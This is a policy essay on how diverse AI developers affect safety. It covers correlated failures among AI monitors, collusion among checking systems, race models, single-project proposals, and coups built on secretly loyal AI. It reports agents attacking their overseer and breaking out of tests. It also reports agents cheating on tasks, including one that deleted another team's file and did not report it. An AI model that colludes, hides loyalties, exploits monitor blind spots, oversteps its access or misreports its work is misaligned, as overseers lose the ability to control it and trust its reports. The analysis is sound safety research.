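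In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had a panel of nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implied, contradicted or left open another. Each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences had also been judged by 100 people, so human disagreement could serve as a measure of difficulty. In this and two similar tests, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. This is fairly good evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, although people and models may find different things hard.

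Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ*, into a number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Infinitely many such judges would be worth only 2.6. The corresponding figure for human judges was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs of sentences, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, so the shared fraction *b* in the common-cause formula is about 0.16, close to the 0.2 in the table's last column. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of the human judges, which is a less objective standard than failing a math problem.

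Models still share failures on math problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. Pairwise correlations are a poor predictor of how often a large group will all fail together, because a few problems that every model gets wrong have little effect on the average correlation.

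Chen's results also contain the best argument for having many models. The strongest model failed on about 16% of the problems, and the other 66 together solved roughly two-thirds of those. A user would still need a way to recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones, and four attempts to build software that picked the right model for each question gained almost nothing. When models are watching for an attack on a computer system, though, an alarm from one may be enough to make people look, if the others don't raise too many false alarms.

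The format of a test also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen asked the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model answered each question correctly when it was multiple choice, but all the models got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers. With four options, some model will usually guess correctly. Real attacks do not come with options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every system would miss an attack.

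A faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this possibility for 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The models tended to miss the same items in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error on each item by only about 5%.

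The evidence that AI models give similar answers is weaker for questions without a right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest used many different images and did not form a second cluster.

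Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which almost guarantees that answers to the same request will look alike. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison. However, nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, and producing a worn-out metaphor is different from failing in a way that lets an attacker through.

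### Does a different developer help?

Models from different developers differ more than models from one developer, but usually not by much. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated when researchers asked one model repeatedly, combined models from one family (a series of related models, normally from one developer), or combined several families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of open-weight models the same claims to judge, then read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

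| Study | What it measured | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Correlation of errors | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that both models accepted | 9.8% | 8.9% |

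Asking one model repeatedly gave a correlation of 0.68, so most of the benefit in that study came from using any different model. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models.

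The bottom two rows of the table show that a lower correlation may do little for safety. If two systems have miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

If two systems each miss 10% of cases, cutting the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both miss the same case from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each system's miss rate to 5% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers that chance to 2%. In this example, two systems from one company that each miss 5% are less likely to fail together than two from rival companies that each miss 10%. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts a second way, they found slightly more shared errors across families than within them.

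In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A few models are unusual enough to add much more than the average newcomer. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that xAI's Grok 4 added an unusual amount to combined forecasts because its predictions were less like those of other leading models.

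It would make sense, then, to measure how different the systems are instead of counting the companies that make them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) did this for 38 models by compressing their answers to everyday questions. Texts that follow the same patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested, though the relationship was modest. Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in majority votes than other equally capable panels.

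Even that is a small gain. An AI system would probably share fewer failures with a human investigator, a conventional program with fixed rules or a physical limit on what a machine can do than with another AI system, but all three alternatives are slower or less flexible.

### Are stronger models more alike?

The 2025 studies suggested that they are. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy:

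similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they agreed 90% of the time, their similarity would be about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

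Some newer results suggest the opposite. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming test, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while the weak ones failed in similar ways. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of practical common sense, also found that failures overlapped most among weaker open-weight models and least for Claude Opus 4.7. However, its measure of overlap automatically falls when one model has far fewer failures than another, so a strong model compared with weak ones will tend to look unusual.

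This question matters less than it seems to, because stronger models could make more similar errors and still fail together less often. *Three Ceilings* assumes that progress removes models' individual mistakes faster than their shared ones, so the remaining errors would be fewer but more alike. If each model's error rate *p* fell from 10% to 2% while the shared fraction of errors *b* rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the floor on joint failure in the common-cause formula would still drop from 2% to 1%. The danger is that people would trust the models with more and have more trouble noticing when all of them were wrong.

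### Would different systems check each other?

An AI system can detect a problem without reporting it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when systems have the same goal but get in each other's way. During a break-in, one company's agent might shut down a server to contain the intruder while another keeps restarting it to protect customers. In a conflict, systems have different goals and do damage in pursuing them. Two governments' defensive agents might each mistake the other's probing for an attack and retaliate before any official could step in. Collusion is cooperation that the people relying on the systems do not want, as when two sellers' pricing agents keep prices high, or when a checker ignores another system's violation in exchange for having its own ignored.

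AI systems that check each other have to avoid both conflict and collusion, and measures against one can encourage the other. Brin's rewards for exposing a misbehaving AI would make collusion less attractive, but they would also give a system a reason to invent accusations or provoke its rival into misbehaving. Courts discourage false accusations by punishing perjury and using a judge who belongs to neither side. But an AI judge trained in much the same way as the AI witnesses may make the same mistakes they do. The checker may also be attacked, and the 2025 report includes a case study of agents that attacked their overseer without any prompting.

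Adding more systems should make secrets harder to keep, but it helps less if the systems share a reason to stay silent. If each of ten systems independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a violation, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. If there is a 30% chance that similar training has made all of them unwilling to report, the chance of silence cannot fall below 30%, however many systems there are. This is another common-cause problem, in which the systems share an unwillingness to report rather than a blind spot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were an extreme case because they all came from one developer.

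Experiments that combine models from different developers have so far mostly studied teamwork. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models on several hard problems. On a molecule-design problem, a model tended to do worse in the trials where the others did better (correlations between −0.45 and −0.20). On a route-planning problem, their scores tended to rise and fall together (correlations of 0.38 to 0.50). So whether the models complement or duplicate each other can depend on the task. But none of these tasks gave a model anything to gain by exposing another or covering for it.

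### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Nearly all of this evidence is about mistakes. Researchers gave models exams, programming problems and forecasting questions, and counted how often they got the same ones wrong. A model trying to escape human control could exploit shared mistakes without any help from its checkers, just by finding something dangerous that they all missed.

Shared aims are a separate danger, because systems that share aims could recognize a violation and let it pass. Measurements of errors cannot rule this out, because whether systems make the same mistakes does not determine whether they will cooperate.

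AI systems with similar aims can be allies or rivals. Two systems that each try to maximize their own company's profit are rivals, while two that both try to reduce human oversight of AI in general have a reason to cooperate. Similar training could plausibly produce either pattern. If it teaches each system to seek high marks from its own grader, a system might expose a rival when that earns higher marks and keep quiet when silence does.

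## Racing, and the case for and against a single project

Competition can also make a developer less careful. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its competitors a month to overtake it, so it may test less if it expects to fall behind. Some people would avoid this by giving all frontier development to a single project run by one national or international body. That would end the race among the developers it replaced, but whoever ran the project would have more powerful AI than anyone else.

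### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

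Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If *μ* is 10, it can make up for only a tenth of that gap.

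Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, it gains and loses something:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. It loses *ε*/*n*.

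Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. The gain from a small cut stays the same, while the expected loss shrinks. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

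| Teams | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 11 | 91% | 82% |

Only the product of *e* and *n* matters in this formula, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing both by building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge.

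Nobody knows the right values of *μ* and *e* for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a lone team is perfectly safe because it has no rival to beat and therefore no reason to cut corners. A real lone team might still be careless because its managers misjudged the danger or a politician set a deadline.

### When another team adds no risk

If skill matters enough, several teams can compete without adding risk. With *μ* = 5 and full enmity, up to five teams all choose complete safety, but a sixth raises the risk to 17%. If the teams do not care who wins, any number can compete safely.

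Extra teams can even reduce the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes more risks. With five teams instead of two, at least one is more likely to be strong, so a weak, risk-taking team is less likely to win. At half enmity and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, but at *μ* = 1 it raises the risk from 56% to 72%. In this example, five teams are safer than two only where the risk is already below about 5%.

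The danger changes again if every team knows how capable the others are. The leader then only needs to be just fast enough to discourage the runner-up, so a larger lead lets it take more precautions. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, from a third of *μ* with two teams to a sixth with five.

In this model, the race is safest when nobody knows anything about anyone's capability. Frontier developers are far from that, since they publish test results and outsiders rank their models within days. But hiding the results would make it harder to build the trust that any agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues recognize.

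### Races with some luck in them

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. The more decisive a lead is, the more a state gains by cutting corners, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

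Luck also affects whether openness or secrecy is safer. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and drop their precautions. When luck plays a large part, the first effect matters more, so openness is safer. Secrecy is safer only when a small lead almost decides the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the safer option changes at about *m* = 6.

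Their historical evidence includes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race, although the Americans built more missiles, which is different from designing them less carefully.

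Another of their results probably matters more for AI. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both states take fewer, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any race was over, so every developer that tests such systems adds some risk even if it never leads.

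A large lead can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races between states, found that a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. A state that expects ruin if it loses may gamble on a system it hasn't tested. Policies meant to keep the United States far ahead of China could therefore make either country more or less careful, depending on how much each fears the other's victory.

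### One mistaken release is enough

Developers can also cause harm without racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the best for everyone and can each take some step alone. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back, but the one who most underestimates the harm will go ahead. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one makes this mistake.

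Suppose that a model is too dangerous to publish and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgments are independent, at least one of five developers releases it in 41% of cases, and at least one of twenty in 88%. Similar training and similar tests would make developers more likely to reach the same judgment. If they all share a single judgment in half of cases and judge independently in the other half, the figures change as follows:

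| Developers | Independent judgments | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Shared errors make a group of AI systems worse at catching an attack, but they help developers hold back a dangerous model, because a single release is enough to spread it. If developers err in different ways, it is more likely that one of them will release the model. However, when developers who think alike make the wrong decision, none of them will object.

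The paper's real examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have imported them, but it took only one who thought that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits became the country's most hated pest. As with the rabbits, nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

Voting is one remedy. If five developers with independent judgments release a model only when a majority thinks it safe, the chance of a wrong release falls from 41% to 0.9%. If they share half of their judgments, the chance with voting is about 5%. Developers who cannot consult each other can instead demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four agents should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds the typical error in its estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly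 argues that agents who allow for the problem largely escape it. But that requires them to want the best for everyone. A company that profits from releasing a model has a reason to accept weaker evidence, so 41% may be too low for real developers.

Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

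In AI, a rule against acting alone should apply to a developer that publishes dangerous model weights, but not to an employee who accuses a developer of carelessness. Attackers can keep the weights even if the developer later withdraws them. If the employee is wrong, the developer can respond to the accusation.

### How developers behaved in 2026

The heads of AI companies describe a position much like that of the teams in the race models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in February that each of the chief executives of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove the executive at once (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include investors, and each team decides for itself how much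 safety to give up. An executive who can be dismissed for being slow may take more risks than that model predicts.

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because people always want the best model. A two-month safety review would use up that lead. He also warned that delaying American releases by a month could endanger the country's lead. But he acknowledged that taking more time to deal with new risks could be safer if American developers were further ahead, which is what the model with public information predicts.

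He also wrote that rivals copy and absorb innovations within months. If so, a developer that comes second loses some customers for a while, and it has less reason to take risks than if the winner took everything. That could change once AI does most AI research. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after that point. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and developers would have the most to gain from cutting corners when their systems were most dangerous.

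In September, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow the improvement of frontier models. Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin describes their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer a collective slowdown to a race but would fare worst if it slowed down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the executives' statements. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which is costly for the company.

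The September statements fit the models, but a developer gives up less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down itself. Better evidence would be a developer that gave up part of its lead without waiting for the others. Anthropic came close when it initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. That delayed sales to the public, but the company could still use the model internally and train the next one, so the decision is weak evidence of whether it would have paused its research.

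### The case for one project

Supporters of a single project want to remove the dilemma by removing the competitors. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a reference to the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The fullest comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can.

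A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. It could have government-grade security, and there would be fewer systems to protect. Overseers would have only one organization to watch, and no other developer in the participating countries could publish a dangerous model after the rest had decided not to.

How much merging developers would reduce racing depends on who stays outside the merger. Of the eleven developers counted near the frontier, five are American and six are Chinese. If only the Americans merged, seven teams would remain, and the chance of disaster in the full-enmity column above would fall only from 91% to 86%. If the Chinese developers also merged into one team, it would fall to 50%. Going from two teams to one reduces the risk most in this model, but it also removes the last rival.

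A merger could also lengthen the American lead. Suppose three equal developers pooled their compute to train one model. If the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a Chinese follower with an unchanged budget would need about a year longer to catch up. The project could spend that year on safety at the point where AI becomes most dangerous.

Forethought doubts that a single project would work out so well. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A large official project might be slow and less inventive. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might refuse to let it pause, however far ahead it was. Teams inside it could still race each other for resources and promotion.

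It is also uncertain whether a single project would better protect model weights from theft. Merging five developers into one would give thieves fewer places to attack. But a project that held all of the West's best AI would be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder. A merger might not reduce the total number of employees and buildings, which some vulnerabilities depend on. Forethought therefore thinks a single project is more likely to keep weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would want them even more. Governments could also provide or require strong security without merging the companies.

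Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It stresses that it is very unsure, and that whether there is one project or several, a well-designed version would be much better than a bad one. The conclusion also depends on Forethought's estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims is below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is 50%, and that racing causes much of the risk, could accept the same arguments and still want one project.

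A merger isn't inevitable either. Rising training costs favor fewer developers, but if the market brings in more than twice the cost of training a frontier model, two companies can split it and both survive. Competition law also works against a monopoly unless a government chooses to create one.

### A seizure of power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that very capable AI could remove this limit in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them but seem to serve the public. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them.

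An executive might instruct AI systems that do research to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI. That generation would then build it into later ones without further human help, until armed forces were using systems with the hidden loyalty. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a signal. Nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive careful testing by a military, and today's systems are not capable enough to carry out the full plan.

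A company executive could try this even if there were several developers, but a single project would make it easier. Outsiders would have no comparable AI to use to inspect the project's systems. Without competitors pushing it to sell its best models, the project could keep them secret for longer. The government and the armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their AI at once.

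Suppose each supplier of an army's AI has an independent 5% chance of having been corrupted. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all of the army's AI is disloyal. With three suppliers that each provide a third, the chance that some of it is disloyal rises to 14%, but the chance that all of it is disloyal falls to about 1 in 8,000. Whether that makes the country safer depends on how much of the army a plotter needs. Davidson and colleagues point out that some past coups needed only a few battalions, because the other forces did not intervene. Having several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the loyal systems would intervene quickly enough.

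Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. If a government sets one up anyway, they want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. They also want several companies to sell access to its models, and no single official to control the main decisions. A leader who meant to seize power might ignore these safeguards, as Forethought also warns. A company can't ignore losing customers to a rival, so competition is a stronger check on a developer than a rule its own leaders can repeal.

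Secrecy would weaken these safeguards further. A government project of this importance would probably be classified, so outsiders would learn about abuses mainly from leaks. If AI systems had replaced most of the researchers, few people would know enough to leak anything.

### A project that several states own

A national project gives other states a reason to build their own or sabotage it, since each would fear being at the owner's mercy. In 1946, the Baruch Plan proposed to avoid this problem for atomic energy by giving ownership to an international body. *An international project to develop AGI* revives the idea for AI, with Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites, as its model. The paper is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought presents as unfinished work.

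The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, with a starting threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so none could run the models alone.

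Countries would vote in proportion to their shares:

| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies (companies would have no vote) | 23% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the vote. The United States and the eight other founders would together hold 67%, just enough, so if even one founder refused, the United States would have to find votes elsewhere. This would limit American power modestly, and only as long as the United States respected the treaty. Forethought admits that most of humanity would be underrepresented, and defends the shares as the most that the United States might accept.

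Leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to switches that shut the data centers down. If any of them could use a switch alone, one leader could block a project that the others rightly wanted, a reverse form of the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If each leader had an independent 10% chance of wrongly shutting the project down, the chance that at least one would do so would be 61%. Requiring several leaders to agree would make wrongful shutdowns less likely, but it would also make it easier for a government to block a shutdown it opposed.

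The main benefit would be that the project, as a monopoly, could slow down without losing to a competitor. China could join later as an ordinary member, but it is hard to see why it would accept a project in which the United States held a majority. If China stayed out, the race between states would continue. The proposal's author tentatively prefers it to the alternatives but has become less sure since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their users want.

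### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped write both the 2013 race model and the paper on the unilateralist's curse, has made the most general argument for central control. His 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been either helpful (white balls) or a mix of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, he counts as destruction anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade.

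If cheap weapons of mass destruction were possible, police would have to stop every person who wanted to use one, and governments would have to stop every country from sheltering such people. Neither is reliably possible today. Bostrom, quoted in The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, concludes that civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" for general protection against such inventions, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention.

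Critics mainly reply that this remedy could also be a catastrophe. A government that could watch everyone could also crush any opposition, and its mistakes would affect the whole world. The LessWrong essay argues that such a government would not need to prevent pandemics to stay in power, and might start one to protect its position. Vaccines, protective equipment and better medicines could reduce the danger from pandemics without giving anyone that much control.

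In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Bostrom's claim is conditional and that he discusses the dangers of surveillance at length. The author conceded part of this. Bostrom offers the black ball as one reason for central control, to be weighed against others. But if a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent, surveillance is worth having only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises the chance of dictatorship, and nobody has good estimates of either.

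As long as frontier training takes large data centers, a government could keep AI development to a single project by having inspectors watch only those data centers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. But if the cost of matching that run's capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about $1.4 million six years later. A government that still wanted a monopoly on that capability would then have to watch many small companies and individuals.

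## Making rules for many developers at once

A government that decides against a single project has to regulate competing developers. Having more of them makes some parts of regulation easier and others harder.

| Task | What more developers add | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Proof of what a careful developer can achieve | More companies lobbying for rules that suit them |
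| Testing | Results to compare | More models to test |
| Detecting violations | Rivals and former employees who can expose a fault | More places to watch |
| Enforcing | The option of suspending one model while users switch to another | Companies that can move abroad or release a model there |
| Agreeing to slow down | Very little | More parties that must agree and trust one another |

Suppose a single national project reported that its agents cheated on 15% of their tasks. Outsiders could not tell whether better training would have prevented this. If a rival's agents cheated on only 1%, a regulator would know a lower rate was possible and could demand it. Economists call this kind of comparison yardstick competition, and regulators use it to judge local monopolies such as water companies.

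Rivals also look for each other's faults. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results. In 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic also reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems, and Meta disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

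Suspending a model is also easier when customers can switch to a competitor. When the US government had Claude Fable 5 temporarily withdrawn in June, users could turn to OpenAI or Google. A government whose army and hospitals all ran on one project's AI might hesitate to switch it off, even after a serious failure.

Having many developers causes the most difficulty when they all have to agree. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of accepting a limit, the chance that all five American frontier developers accept it is 59%. Adding the six Chinese ones lowers the chance of unanimous acceptance to 31%.

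### How often agents cheat

The least careful developer can account for most of the harm, and developers now differ enormously on at least one measure, how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan includes a test of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026. Twenty models faced 25 scenarios, with repeated runs, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

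Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
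|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Various | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google made both. Regulators would therefore learn little about a particular model from its developer's license, and would have to test each one. The two worst models were closed, so keeping weights private does not by itself make an agent behave well.

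Suppose that 90% of the world's agents ran on a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and 10% on one that cheats 62.8% of the time. The overall rate would be 7.0%, and the worse model would account for nine-tenths of the cheating. Halving the better model's rate would lower the overall rate only to 6.6%, while halving the worse model's would lower it to 3.9%. A regulator should therefore spend most of its effort on the worst widely used models, which may not be the most capable ones.

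The scores are too imprecise for a strict legal limit. Given the margin of error, Claude Opus 5.5's score could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so nobody could say with confidence whether it met a 5% limit. Narrowing that margin to one percentage point either way would take roughly eleven times as much testing. The testers' workload also depends on the number of releases as well as the number of companies, since five of the models that Gray Swan lists came from two developers within nine days in November.

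A single score can also mislead. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. On requests for help with biological weapons, one attempt got past the protections of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. Astra's advantage matters much less against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 96% chance against Neon.

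Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to developers, so a second source would be useful. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to read a model's reasoning and actions and flag cheating. The institute calls its results lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

### Testing before release

Hassabis's proposed standards body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine American stockbrokers or bar them from the business. Brokers have to join that authority, but Hassabis would make the AI tests voluntary at first, and developers with something to hide would have little reason to volunteer.

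Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a law requiring outside evaluators to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, with protections against political favoritism. A government agency could do the testing, or officials could authorize and inspect private evaluators.

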